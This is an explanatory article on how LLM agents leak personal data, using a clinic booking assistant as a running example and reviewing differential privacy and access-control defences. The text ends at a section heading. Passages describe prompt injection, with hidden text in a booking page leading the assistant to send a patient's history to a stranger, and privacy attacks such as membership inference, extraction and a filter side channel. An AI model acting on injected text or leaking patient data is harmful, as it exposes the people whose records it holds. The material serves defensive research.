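# Privacy leaks from a model's training data and from the agent system around it

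## How an agent handles personal data and where the data can leak

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that predicts which words should come next in a text. An AI agent uses an LLM to break a goal into steps, look things up and act through other software until the task is complete. Agents now read patient records, payroll tables and private mail. Personal data can leak from them in two ways. The model can reproduce text from its training data, or the system around the model can pass on data it fetched for the task.

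When language models worked only as chatbots, privacy questions mostly concerned the training text. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in LLM agents, point out that a chatbot had one obvious place for a safeguard, a filter on the final answer. An agent has no such single checkpoint because it moves data through queries, search results, notes and messages before it produces an answer.

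### From training to a running agent

Training sets a model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output for a given input. Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. They may then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller collection suited to one purpose. The weights can hold enough of the training text for the model to reproduce some passages, including names and numbers, even though they don't store the text as files. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Personal Data Processing Relating to AI Model Development*, the European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that models trained on personal data cannot always count as anonymous.

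A model's weights don't change after training, so anything new has to reach the model through the context window, the text it reads when it produces an output. The window holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the system has fetched. A language model has no memory of its own, according to AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority. The model can use yesterday's conversation only if it is in the window.

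Retrieval adds outside material to the model's context window. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program converts each stored passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the request in the same way and copies the passages with the closest embeddings into the window. Other agents write database queries and read the rows returned.

The model needs tool calls to act on anything outside its context window. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work. The model writes structured text that names a tool, such as a calendar or an email program, and the arguments to pass to it. Software around the model intercepts that text, runs the tool and adds the result to the context window. The model then reads the longer window and writes either another call or a final answer.

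To keep information between sessions, an agent writes notes to a memory store and reads them back later. Some systems divide the work among several agents, which send each other messages. Operators also keep logs of prompts, calls and errors. The AEPD guide treats memory and logs separately because the agent uses its memory to do the work, while people use the logs to supervise the agent.

### A clinic's booking assistant

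For example, a clinic might fine-tune a model on its old patient notes and use it to build a booking assistant that can also read the clinic's live patient records. A receptionist asks the assistant to book a patient with a knee injury to see a surgeon at another practice. The patient's record also contains a diagnosis of depression, which the surgeon's booking desk doesn't need to know about.

The model's weights may already contain the patient's diagnosis, since her old notes were part of the fine-tuning data. The diagnosis also enters the context window when the assistant looks up her phone number and the record store returns her whole record. Nobody outside the clinic has seen it yet, and perhaps nobody will, but the input to every later step includes it.

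The surgeon's practice takes bookings through an online form with a free-text box. The assistant fills the box with a short summary of the patient's record, including the depression, and submits it as the argument of a tool call. The receptionist sees only an appointment on Tuesday. AEPD describes calls to outside services as "de facto partial outputs". They leave the organisation without being addressed to the user, who may never notice them.

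The assistant hands the insurance check to a second agent, and the easy way to brief that agent is to forward everything. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a privacy benchmark for multi-agent systems, reports this happening in an audit of healthcare workflows. A scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

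After the booking, the assistant saves a note to memory that the patient prefers mornings and takes medication for depression. The risk this note poses depends on how the clinic organises the assistant's memory. AEPD contrasts one large repository, from which the agent picks what it needs, with a memory that separates data by purpose, case and user. In the large repository, the note can turn up months later in a session about someone else, or be shown to a colleague who is not involved in this patient's care.

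The final answer can also state the diagnosis, or reveal data without stating it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker who sends harmless-looking requests to a model with a secret number in its context window and gradually learns how the number affects the replies. On Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, the method recovered all four digits of a secret in 82% of cases. On two of the eight models in the study, it did no better than guessing on secrets longer than four digits. The 82% figure does not carry over to medical records, because a diagnosis is not a four-digit number. But a filter that searches answers for the word "depression" would miss a leak of this type.

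Most of these steps leave a copy in the logs: the record query, the text for the form, the message to the insurance agent, and any intermediate reasoning the model wrote out. If the clinic rents its model from an outside company, some of those logs may be stored on that company's servers. AEPD notes that a model used for several purposes within one organisation gathers the prompts from all of them. Its log can then be used to build a fuller profile of a person than the data from any single task would allow.

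### Telling a model-level leak from a system-level leak

If the assistant tells the wrong person about the depression, the information might come from the old notes, through the model's weights, or from the live record, through the context window. The output can look the same in both cases. The leak is model-level if it would remain when the same weights ran with no store, tools or history, and system-level otherwise.

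A single run that leaks no personal data is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised any, because models choose their words partly at random. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes newer work that measures memorisation as a probability for this reason. A tester would have to try many prompts many times before ruling out the model's weights as a source of leaks.

Finding the source of a leak is worth the trouble because the source determines which repair can work. If the clinic retrained its model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation, the assistant would still paste live records into the surgeon's form. Tighter access control (rules on who may read a record) or information-flow control (rules on where its contents may travel) would not remove an old diagnosis from the model's weights.

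Evertz and colleagues ran the closest published experiment to this test. They tested models alone, without any integrations, and then the same kind of models with a single tool. The secret was an invented string that they had told the model to protect, so it was in the text the model read and not in its training data. Both parts of the experiment therefore concern system-level leaks, and comparing them doesn't separate those leaks from training-data leaks.

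Du and colleagues discuss worked examples in a prompt as a further stage at which a model learns, alongside pre-training and fine-tuning data. By the test above, those examples belong to the system, because they disappear with the prompt. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and Carlini, 2023) describes a case that is harder to classify. Some systems include a filter that stops the model from repeating its training data. Because the filter's behaviour depends on what the training set contains, an attacker can exploit it to recover private keys from that set, even keys that the model never memorised. These keys are training data, but an attacker could not recover them from the weights alone. By the same test this is a system-level leak, which seems right because the filter brings the training set into the running system and is the part that needs fixing.

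Data can also move from the system into the model when logs are reused to adjust it, which AEPD's guide lists as a risk. If the clinic fine-tunes its next model on this year's logs, the knee patient's diagnosis, logged during a booking, may end up in the new weights. AEPD stresses that an agent's everyday "learning" does not have this effect, because it changes the notes in memory and leaves the weights alone.

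Membership inference and extraction are names for attacks on both a model's training data and an agent's document store. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record is in one of these collections. If the collection consists of notes from a depression clinic, membership alone reveals a patient's diagnosis, even if the attacker never learns what the notes say. Extraction means getting a system to output the data itself, word for word or nearly so. Extraction from a model trained on the clinic's notes would yield a sentence from an old note, while extraction from the clinic's record store would yield the patient's current file.

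### Who can observe each channel

For Lahjouji and Colaco, the decisive question about any adversary is whether it sees only the final answer or also the intermediate data. Stored records deserve a separate category because people can read them long after the task is over. The clinic example therefore has three kinds of observer. A user, such as the receptionist, sees answers. A tool or a peer agent, such as the surgeon's booking system, receives whatever the assistant sends to it. An operator or an intruder sees what the system has stored.

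| Channel | The diagnosis in the clinic example | Who could observe it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Traces of the old notes | A user whose prompts draw them out; anyone who obtains a copy of the weights | Model |
| Retrieved record | The full record in the context window | The operator of the record store; the company that runs the model | System |
| Tool argument | The summary in the free-text box | The surgeon's practice and the supplier of its booking form | System |
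| Message to another agent | The forwarded record | The insurance agent and whoever operates it | System |
| Memory note | The remark about medication | Users in later sessions; an operator of, or intruder in, the memory store | System |
| Final answer | A statement or an indirect trace | The receptionist, or anyone else who receives the answer | Either |
| Log | Copies from the other steps | The clinic's IT staff, the model's provider, an intruder | System |

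El Yagoubi and colleagues also list seven channels, but they separate what an agent sends to a tool from what the tool returns, add the files that an agent creates, and leave out the model's weights.

The product's design also affects what each observer can see. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes supporting evidence and tool arguments among the things a system may show an outsider. If the clinic's assistant showed the receptionist the record behind each booking, the receptionist would see the retrieved data as well as the answers.

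### Attacks and ordinary mistakes

In the clinic story so far, the assistant had more data than it needed and shared it too freely, though nobody attacked the clinic. Du and colleagues describe a similar case in an office, where an assistant drafts an email to John's manager and mentions that John is talking to other companies about a new job. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and the assistant may have been authorised to read the information. AEPD therefore separates threats that arise within authorised processing of personal data from those that arise when someone collects, uses or discloses data without authority.

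An attacker can force the same disclosure by prompt injection, which means placing text in the content an agent reads so that the agent mistakes it for an instruction. This works because instructions and data enter the model's context window as a single stream of plain text, as Evertz and colleagues explain. Training encourages the model to prioritize the operator's instructions, but no hard boundary enforces this. The attacker can type the text into the agent (direct injection) or hide it in an email, web page or document that the agent later opens (indirect injection). If the surgeon's booking page carried such text, the clinic's assistant might send the patient's history to a stranger while the receptionist believes it is checking for free appointments.

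*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) sorts incidents with personal data into five types and lists three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The booking assistant has all three and could hardly do its job without them.

A system's leak rate on ordinary tasks estimates how often it will leak data by accident. Its resistance to deliberate attacks needs a separate measurement, the attack success rate, which may have little bearing on ordinary use.

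### When a disclosure counts as a leak

The clinic must share some data to book anything, so secrecy alone is a poor standard. Many researchers rely instead on contextual integrity, a theory associated with Helen Nissenbaum, which holds that a disclosure is acceptable when it fits the norms of its setting. In Mireshghallah and Li's summary, this depends on the sender, the person the data is about, the recipient, the type of data and the terms on which it is shared. The patient's doctor may properly mention her depression in a referral letter to the surgeon if, for example, her medication affects the anaesthetic. Including the same fact in a booking form read by the surgeon's front desk breaks the norm.

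Norms are hard to score by machine, and researchers have simplified them in different ways. El Yagoubi and colleagues give each test case a set of private fields, *V*, and a smaller set, *A*, that the task requires. A leak occurs when any field in *V* but not in *A* appears in a channel, either word for word or closely paraphrased. For the knee appointment, *A* might hold a name, a phone number and a preferred time. Under this rule, the record forwarded to the insurance agent is a leak even if no outsider ever reads it. They defend this strict rule on the grounds that data protection laws require organisations to limit internal sharing too, and that internal copies give attackers more to target.

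Huang and colleagues define leakage more narrowly. They compare the items a system selects for internal use ("internal exposure") with the items an attacker can recover from what is visible ("external leakage"). If the attacker can see only the appointment confirmation, and it reveals nothing from the forwarded record, then forwarding the record counts only as internal exposure. Percentages from the two studies therefore can't be compared directly, because they measure different events.

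Evertz and colleagues plant a fixed secret string and count a leak only when that exact string appears in output that the attacker can observe. Scoring therefore requires no judgement about norms, and two people scoring the same transcript would always agree. However, the measure misses paraphrases, so a booking form that described the patient as "under treatment for low mood" would not count as a leak. The researchers present the measure as a lower bound, reasoning that a system unable to protect one fixed string is unlikely to protect anything subtler.

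## What differential privacy guarantees, and for which data

Differential privacy (DP) puts a proven limit on what anyone can learn about one unit of data from the result of a computation, whatever attack they use and whatever they already know. A planted secret string, by contrast, can expose a leak but can't show that no leak exists. For an agent, it matters a great deal that the limit covers only the data the computation read, and that the designers choose what counts as one unit.

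### The definition

Suppose the clinic with the booking assistant holds two versions of its old notes. *D* contains the note that records the knee patient's depression, and *D′* is the same collection without that note. Training involves random choices, so the same procedure *M* can turn *D* into many different models, some more likely than others. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, a survey of DP for retrieval systems, gives the standard definition. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every such pair of neighbouring datasets, and every set *S* of possible results, satisfies

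Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The left side is the probability that training with the note gives a result in *S*. The right side has the same probability for training without the note. *S* can be any set of results, such as all the models that complete the patient's name with "depression". The inequality must also hold with *D* and *D′* swapped.

The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how far apart the two probabilities may be. If ε and δ are both 0, the probabilities are equal and the model carries no trace of the note. At ε = 2, one may be up to e², or about 7.4, times the other. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000. δ (delta) lets them differ by an additional amount. A procedure that published the note word for word with probability δ could still meet the definition, so δ has to be tiny.

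Zhang also describes composition and post-processing. Under composition, the privacy budgets of several DP computations on the same data add up. Under post-processing, anything computed from a DP result alone keeps the same guarantee, but a computation that reads the raw data again does not.

### Training with DP, step by step

Developers usually train models under this definition with DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training works by computing gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how to change the weights so that the model predicts a given text better. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, write out the private version as a loop:

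1. The program draws a random batch of training examples. Each example enters with a small fixed probability, independently of the others.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length *C*. A gradient *v* becomes *v* × min(1, *C*/‖*v*‖), so a long one shrinks to length *C* and a short one stays as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, divides by the target batch size *B*, and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation *Cσ*/*B* to every number in the list. The developers choose *σ*, the noise multiplier.
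5. It updates the weights with this noisy average and starts again.

Clipping is needed because one very unusual note could otherwise produce a gradient large enough to detect despite the noise. After clipping, the note can shift the average by at most *C*/*B*. The noise is on the same scale, so the shift is hard to tell from chance.

Every pass through the loop uses some of the privacy budget, and the developers need to know the total. For any given result, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under *D* to its probability under *D′*. Accounting software calculates the distribution of this loss over the whole run and converts it into an ε and a δ. The total is far lower than a simple sum over the steps, partly because the batches are random, so even someone who saw the weights after every step would not know which steps had used the note.

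### The limit on membership inference

A limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. An attacker studies a model and has to decide whether the patient's note was in the training set. Let *S* be the set of models for which the attacker answers yes. If the note was there, Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] is the chance of a correct yes, the true-positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] is the chance of a mistaken yes, the false-positive rate (FPR). Putting these names into the definition gives

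TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Suppose ε = 2, δ is negligible and an attacker accepts a 1% false-positive rate. If the note was in the training data, the attacker would detect it at most e² × 1%, or about 7.4%, of the time.

For large ε, the right side exceeds 100% and the formula no longer limits the TPR. Applying the definition to the attacker's "no" answers, with *D* and *D′* swapped, gives another limit: TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − FPR). The lower of the two applies. With a 1% false-positive rate and ignoring δ, the limits are as follows.

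| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 6 | 99.8% |
| 10 | over 99.99% |
| 14 | over 99.9999% |

Even at ε = 2, an attacker who accepts a 12% false-positive rate could in principle reach a true-positive rate of 88%. These figures describe the best conceivable attack, and experiments are needed to measure how well real attacks do.

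Ganesh and colleagues argue that DP is stricter than some organisations need. Their example is a trading company that trains a coding assistant on its own code. Staff are allowed to know that a secret trading algorithm exists, as long as they can't get the assistant to reproduce it. The researchers therefore limit the chance of reconstructing a secret but don't protect membership. In their tests, choosing training examples for this goal cut the noise about eightfold compared with running DP-SGD on the whole dataset. This weaker guarantee would not suit the clinic, because membership alone can reveal a diagnosis.

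### VaultGemma

The main test of DP in pre-training is VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters (weights) that Google released in 2025. Google trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on the data mixture used for the earlier Gemma 2 models (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). The mixture holds 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code and scientific articles. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

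Training ran for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The 13 trillion training tokens fill roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a given batch and took part in about four steps on average. The huge batches also reduced the noise in each update, since step 4 of the loop divides it by *B*. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that DP training calls for a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training with the same amount of compute.

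Training with differential privacy lowers a model's scores. The VaultGemma technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easier school science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
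| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (reasoning about social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | no score |
| TriviaQA (factual trivia) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and McKenna say VaultGemma performs roughly as well as non-private models from about five years earlier. That is a little generous on HellaSwag, where GPT-2 scores almost nine points higher. VaultGemma falls furthest behind Gemma 3 on trivia, where it scores less than a third as high. One would expect DP to hurt most there, because an obscure fact may appear in only a handful of sequences.

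To test for memorization, the team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no exact copies and no near-copies that differed by up to 10%. Every Gemma model without DP reproduced some of its training text in the same test.

No model larger than VaultGemma seems to have been pre-trained with DP and released since. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for DP training, mentions fine-tuning models of several billion parameters with DP, but the only pre-trained model it names is VaultGemma. An audit from November 2026, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, still uses VaultGemma as its example of DP pre-training, and Google DeepMind still lists it as the most capable DP language model. VaultGemma is far smaller than the models that run today's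 agents, so nobody has yet shown what trade-offs DP pre-training would involve at their scale.

### What counts as one unit

VaultGemma's ε of 2 applies to each sequence, not to each document or person. When preparing the data, Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that was never trained on it, but if the fact appears in many sequences, the model can generally provide it. They add that a guarantee per user would be better wherever the developers can tell which data belong to which user.

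Repetition weakens the guarantee further. Google drew documents from some sources more than once, usually fewer than three times but up to seven. The technical report counts repeated sequences as separate units, so the guarantee would have to cover the removal of all seven copies to hide the presence of a text that occurs seven times.

A general rule called group privacy gives a limit for this. Removing one copy can change a probability by a factor of up to e², so removing all seven, one at a time, can change it by a factor of up to e^(2×7) = e^14, or about 1.2 million. The group's ε is therefore 14. Its δ also grows, to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ × (1 + e² + e⁴ + … + e¹²), or about 0.00002.

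At ε = 14 the limit excludes almost nothing. The formula would still allow an attacker with a false-positive rate of one in a million to identify practically every text in the training set. The table above shows how quickly the protection weakens. With two copies (ε = 4), the limit on the true-positive rate at 1% false positives is already 55%, and with three copies (ε = 6) it is 99.8%.

This doesn't mean that VaultGemma leaks texts that occur seven times, because the group rule has to hold for every DP procedure, including one in which each copy pushes the result as far as possible in the same direction. A closer analysis of DP-SGD might give a much better figure, and the memorization test found no memorization. But that test tried only one kind of attack, and the proof adds very little further assurance for such texts.

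For the clinic, the sensible unit to protect would be the patient. Grislain (2024), in *RAG with Differential Privacy*, notes that DP-SGD can protect whole people if every training example belongs to exactly one person, and that developers can merge a person's examples to achieve this. If the clinic protected single notes instead, a patient with twenty notes would fall under the group rule. Zhang works through this case with ε = 10 for each medical record and gets a limit of ε = 200 for the patient.

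The guarantee also covers only the stage of training in which the developers used DP. If a clinic fine-tuned VaultGemma on its notes without DP, those notes would have no guarantee. If it instead fine-tuned an ordinary model with DP, the guarantee would cover the notes but not the web text the model was pretrained on. The VaultGemma team warn that calling the second model "private" may give people a false sense of security.

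### Rare facts and false ones

A DP model may make false statements about facts it couldn't learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that DP models make more false statements than models trained without DP. They had models write Wikipedia articles from their titles, then used software to split each text into single claims and check them against the real article. On AI topics, the real articles supported an average of 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. On science topics, the figures were 39.5% and 50.4%. GPT-2 scored 39.1% on the same science articles, even though all of them were written after its training ended.

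DP may not account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 has a newer training recipe. The older Gemma 2 shares VaultGemma's data and also scored higher, but the version in the study has twice as many parameters. A fine-tuning experiment by Ramesh and colleagues isolates the effect of DP better. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles with and without DP. On AI topics, 37.7% of the model's claims were correct without DP, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 produced no measurable improvement. The drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant on AI topics, but it was on science topics.

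Noise probably causes factual errors by flattening the model's predictions, which moves probability from the right next word to many others, some of them wrong. The DP models often scored better on a common measure of quality, how well a model predicts real text, even though they got more facts wrong.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts to measure how often a fact must appear before a DP model learns it. Without DP, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned no facts even at 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in total. These thresholds may well differ for larger models. A clinic that used DP training to keep patients' details out of its model would still have to check whether the model produced invented details instead.

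### Why DP training does not protect a record in the context window

DP training produces weights, *M*(*D*), and limits how much they depend on any one unit of the training set *D*. When the booking assistant runs, it computes an answer, *f*(*M*(*D*), *c*), from those weights and its context window, *c*. By post-processing, the answer still reveals little about any one unit of *D*. But the guarantee doesn't limit what the answer reveals about *c*. A function that copies *c* straight into its output meets the definition perfectly, because the copy doesn't depend on the training data.

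If the knee patient joined the clinic after training had finished, the model has perfect privacy for her in the DP sense (ε = 0), because her data never entered the training set. The assistant can still leak her live record. Grislain states that, in retrieval systems, private fine-tuning cannot help protect documents that reach the model through the prompt.

### DP for retrieved documents

A DP mechanism that protects the record store has to run while the system answers. *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses voting. The system fetches, say, 50 relevant documents and gives each one to a separate copy of the model. Each copy votes for the next token of the answer. The system adds noise to the vote counts, outputs the winning token and repeats the process for the following token. Replacing one document changes at most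 one vote, and the noise hides that difference.

Every token uses some of the privacy budget, and a long answer can use it all up. In the researchers' example, a system asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is outputs "The Great Gatsby is a" and runs out before the word "novel". Their improved version uses less of the budget on tokens that need no private documents, such as "Gatsby". A noisy test checks whether enough voters agree with the token that the model would produce without any documents. If they do, the system outputs that token. The main draw on the budget comes only from tokens where too few voters agree.

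On 100 trivia questions, with the small model OPT 1.3B, the improved version answered 48% correctly at ε = 5 per answer, 57% at ε = 10 and 61% at ε = 40. The basic version reached 40%, 49% and 51%. Across several models, all since superseded, the improved version mostly needed an ε of 10 or more to beat a model with no documents. It also has to run the model about 50 times for every token. The test questions favoured the method too, since Koga and colleagues dropped any question with fewer than 20 relevant documents because DP would probably fail on those.

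A membership attack on this system at ε = 10 did no better than chance. Zhang cautions against attributing this to the privacy guarantee, because ε = 10 would permit an almost perfect attack. The result is encouraging for this mechanism on this set of documents, but another attack might do better.

Grislain's system applies DP to the search as well as the answer. It uses a noisy threshold to select the relevant documents. The model then reads each one separately, and the system combines the predictions, limiting the influence of each, and picks the next token partly at random. Grislain tested it on about 5,000 synthetic medical records about made-up diseases, so the model could not already know the answers. At ε ≈ 5, accuracy became reasonable only for diseases that appeared in at least 100 records.

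Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, give up the formal guarantee in the hope of better answers. They multiply the embeddings of documents and queries by the same secret random matrix. This roughly preserves distances, so the search still finds relevant text, though it sometimes picks a near neighbour of the best match. Leakage here means personal details an attacker managed to extract.

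| Standard retrieval system | No protection | Random projection | Koga's method, ε = 10 | Koga's method, ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, GPT-2: items leaked | 217 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Court cases, Qwen3-4B: leakage rate | 21.3% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Court cases, Qwen3-4B: answer score (F1) | 97.3 | 95.4 | 93.5 | 94.3 |
| Court cases, Llama3-1B: answer score (F1) | 97.2 | 66.7 | 42.4 | 43.3 |

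On these tests, random projection leaked about as little as the DP method and gave better answers. However, the attackers saw only the text of answers, and the researchers assumed that the system would block any query after ten repeats. In the standard design, the model still reads the retrieved document in plain text, so random projection would not help prevent the booking assistant's mistake, which begins after the search has correctly found the patient's record.

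### The budget for 100 answers

An agent gives many answers that draw on the same records, and under composition their privacy losses add up. If each answer has ε = 0.1, a hundred answers have a combined ε of 10, and δ also grows a hundredfold. For an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate, the guarantee limits the true-positive rate to 1.1% after one answer but allows over 99.99% after a hundred.

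The advanced composition theorem gives a tighter bound on the total ε but slightly increases δ. For *T* answers with budget ε each, and an extra allowance of δ′, the total is √(2*T* ln(1/δ′)) × ε + *T*ε(e^ε − 1). With *T* = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ of one in a million, the total is about 6.3, which still leaves almost no protection, as the table above shows.

No system described here gives useful answers at ε = 0.1. The lowest budget Koga and colleagues tried was ε = 2. A hundred answers at their more useful setting, ε = 10, add up to ε = 1,000, and Zhang calculates that the sharper theorems barely reduce the total at that size.

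Zhang describes two ways to stop the total privacy loss from growing. A system called MURAG gives each document its own privacy budget and stops using the document once that budget is used up. In the simplest setting, each document can be used only once. If one query in four uses a document, it has an even chance of being gone in fewer than three queries. The clinic could book the knee patient's appointment and then find that the assistant could no longer retrieve her record. The second way is to generate a synthetic set of documents once, under DP, and answer every question from that set. The privacy budget then stays fixed however many questions people ask, but the assistant can never use details that the synthetic set lacks.

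All of these guarantees also assume that users see only the answers. If the system displays its sources, a record might appear with probability 1 when it is in the store, and it appears with probability 0 when it is not. For any ε, the definition then holds only if δ is at least 1, which means no protection.

### Questions about many records and questions about one

A question such as "What do our knee patients usually take for pain?" suits DP well. Hundreds of records are relevant, and removing one hardly changes the answer, so a little noise does no harm. Grislain says the system will, by design, censor knowledge that is too specific to one individual. That behaviour is desirable for medical research on a record store.

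The receptionist's question is about one person. Suppose answering it requires the knee patient's ten-digit phone number, which appears only in her record. Without the record, a system could do little better than guess, and would be right about once in ten billion tries. Differential privacy limits the chance with her record to e^ε times the chance without it, plus δ. At ε = 10, the first term is about two in a million. With the δ of one in ten thousand that Koga and colleagues used, the assistant would find the right number at most about once in ten thousand tries.

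Better engineering can't fix this, because the limit applies to every DP system. For a DP system to give the right phone number nine times in ten, ε would have to be about 23. The limit would then allow the same success rate for anyone else who asked, because the definition doesn't distinguish a receptionist with good reason to call the patient from a stranger who wants her number.

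## What access control and information-flow control guarantee

Access control and information-flow control (IFC) can apply different rules to the receptionist and the stranger. Access control restricts who may read the knee patient's phone number. IFC tracks the number after someone reads it and restricts where it may go next. Neither adds noise, so the receptionist gets all ten digits.

### The check before a record enters the context window

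An access-control check determines whether a reader may perform a given action on a record. The clinic's rules might let the receptionist read contact details and create appointments but not read diagnoses. When she asks the assistant to book the knee appointment, the record store runs the check before returning any data, and the assistant gets only the patient's name, phone number and preferred times. The depression diagnosis never enters the context window, so it can't end up in the booking form, the message to the insurance agent, the memory note or the logs.

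This works only if the rules can apply to parts of a record. Lahjouji and Colaco describe database rules for single rows and columns. They also describe data warehouses that tie every query to a declared purpose, where software generates a masked view of the tables for each purpose. The view for booking queries would then have no diagnosis column.

The guarantee resembles differential privacy with ε and δ set to 0. If two record stores differ only in one record that the receptionist may not read, a system that removes forbidden records first will run the same computation on both, so every answer to the receptionist has the same probability with either store. The guarantee covers only readers whom the rules exclude. The patient's doctor may read the whole record, so the guarantee does not limit what an answer reveals about it to the doctor.

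### Filtering before and after the search

A retrieval system can check permissions before or after it searches for passages. Suppose the clinic's system is set to retrieve five passages for the model. If it checks first, it searches only the passages the receptionist may read and returns the best five. If it checks afterwards, it finds the best five in the whole collection and then drops any she may not read. If three of those come from psychiatric notes, the model gets only two passages, even when the collection holds other permitted ones that would have helped.

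Filtering after ranking also weakens the guarantee. No forbidden text reaches the model, but forbidden passages have pushed permitted ones out of the top five and so changed the answer. A receptionist who kept getting few results for one patient could guess that the clinic holds restricted notes about that patient. Filtering before ranking avoids this, provided the ranking doesn't use statistics from the whole collection, such as how rare a word is. However, the search program then needs every reader's access rights at the time of the search.

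A filter on the finished answer is weaker still, because the model has already read the forbidden passage and any sentence it writes may depend on that passage.

### Where access control stops

The result of an access check depends on whose identity the store receives. Agents often log in to a record store under their own accounts, with rights wide enough for every task they might do. The store then checks what the agent may read rather than what the receptionist may read, so she can get records through the agent that she has no right to read herself. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend limiting the agent to what the current task needs. A strict version would allow a read only if both the agent and the person it works for have the right.

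Access control can also fail when data is copied. A search index holds copies of passages, usually with a copy of their permissions. If the clinic withdraws a temporary doctor's access at noon and the index updates at midnight, the doctor can search the old notes for another twelve hours. Notes in the assistant's memory may carry no permissions. Lahjouji and Colaco found no mechanism that deletes or revokes data once an agent has written it to memory or an index.

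Even a perfect access check doesn't control what happens to data after a permitted read. When a doctor asks the assistant to write a referral letter to the surgeon, the diagnosis belongs in the context window, and the check correctly allows it. The assistant could then also paste the diagnosis into the booking form. Restricting who may use the email tool doesn't help much either. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that where a system permits email, an injected instruction can still cause it to send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

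### Why weights have no filter per reader

Once a model has been fine-tuned on documents with mixed permissions, access control has no separate records to check. Training adjusts the same weights for every document, and the model uses those weights for every reader. No separate part of the weights holds the psychiatric notes, so the clinic can only give the receptionist access to the whole model or to none of it.

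One reply is to train separately for each permission group. The clinic could keep a base model trained without patient data and train several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to it. One adapter would learn from documents that reception staff may read and another from the psychiatric notes. The system would load only the adapters that match the user's rights. The receptionist's answers then couldn't depend on the psychiatric notes, because none of the loaded weights were trained on them.

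The guarantee is sound but hard to maintain. With ten groups of documents, readers could hold up to 1,023 different combinations of rights. Few organisations would train an adapter for each combination, and ten adapters loaded together may work less well than one trained on all the documents they cover. Changes in permissions are a worse problem, because if the clinic moves a note to a stricter group, the old adapter keeps traces of the note until someone retrains it. In a record store, the same change means editing one rule, so documents whose permissions change often are better kept there.

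### Asking the model to enforce the rules

A simpler design puts every record in the context window and tells the model the user's role. Lahjouji and Colaco report that even strong models handled conflicting permissions and role-dependent access poorly in benchmarks. They give no error rates, and newer models may do better. But even a good score wouldn't guarantee that the model keeps a forbidden record private, because the record is still in the context window from which the model computes its answer.

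The alternative is to let ordinary code decide. Some database agents let the model write a query, then check it against the access policy before running it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies the same idea to outgoing data, which is a form of information-flow control. Its software keeps a list of the records an agent has read and checks each outgoing call against the destination. For an unfamiliar recipient, a checker compares the text with all of those records to catch paraphrases and coded references. It returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", because an explanation might reveal the data.

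### Labels and how they combine

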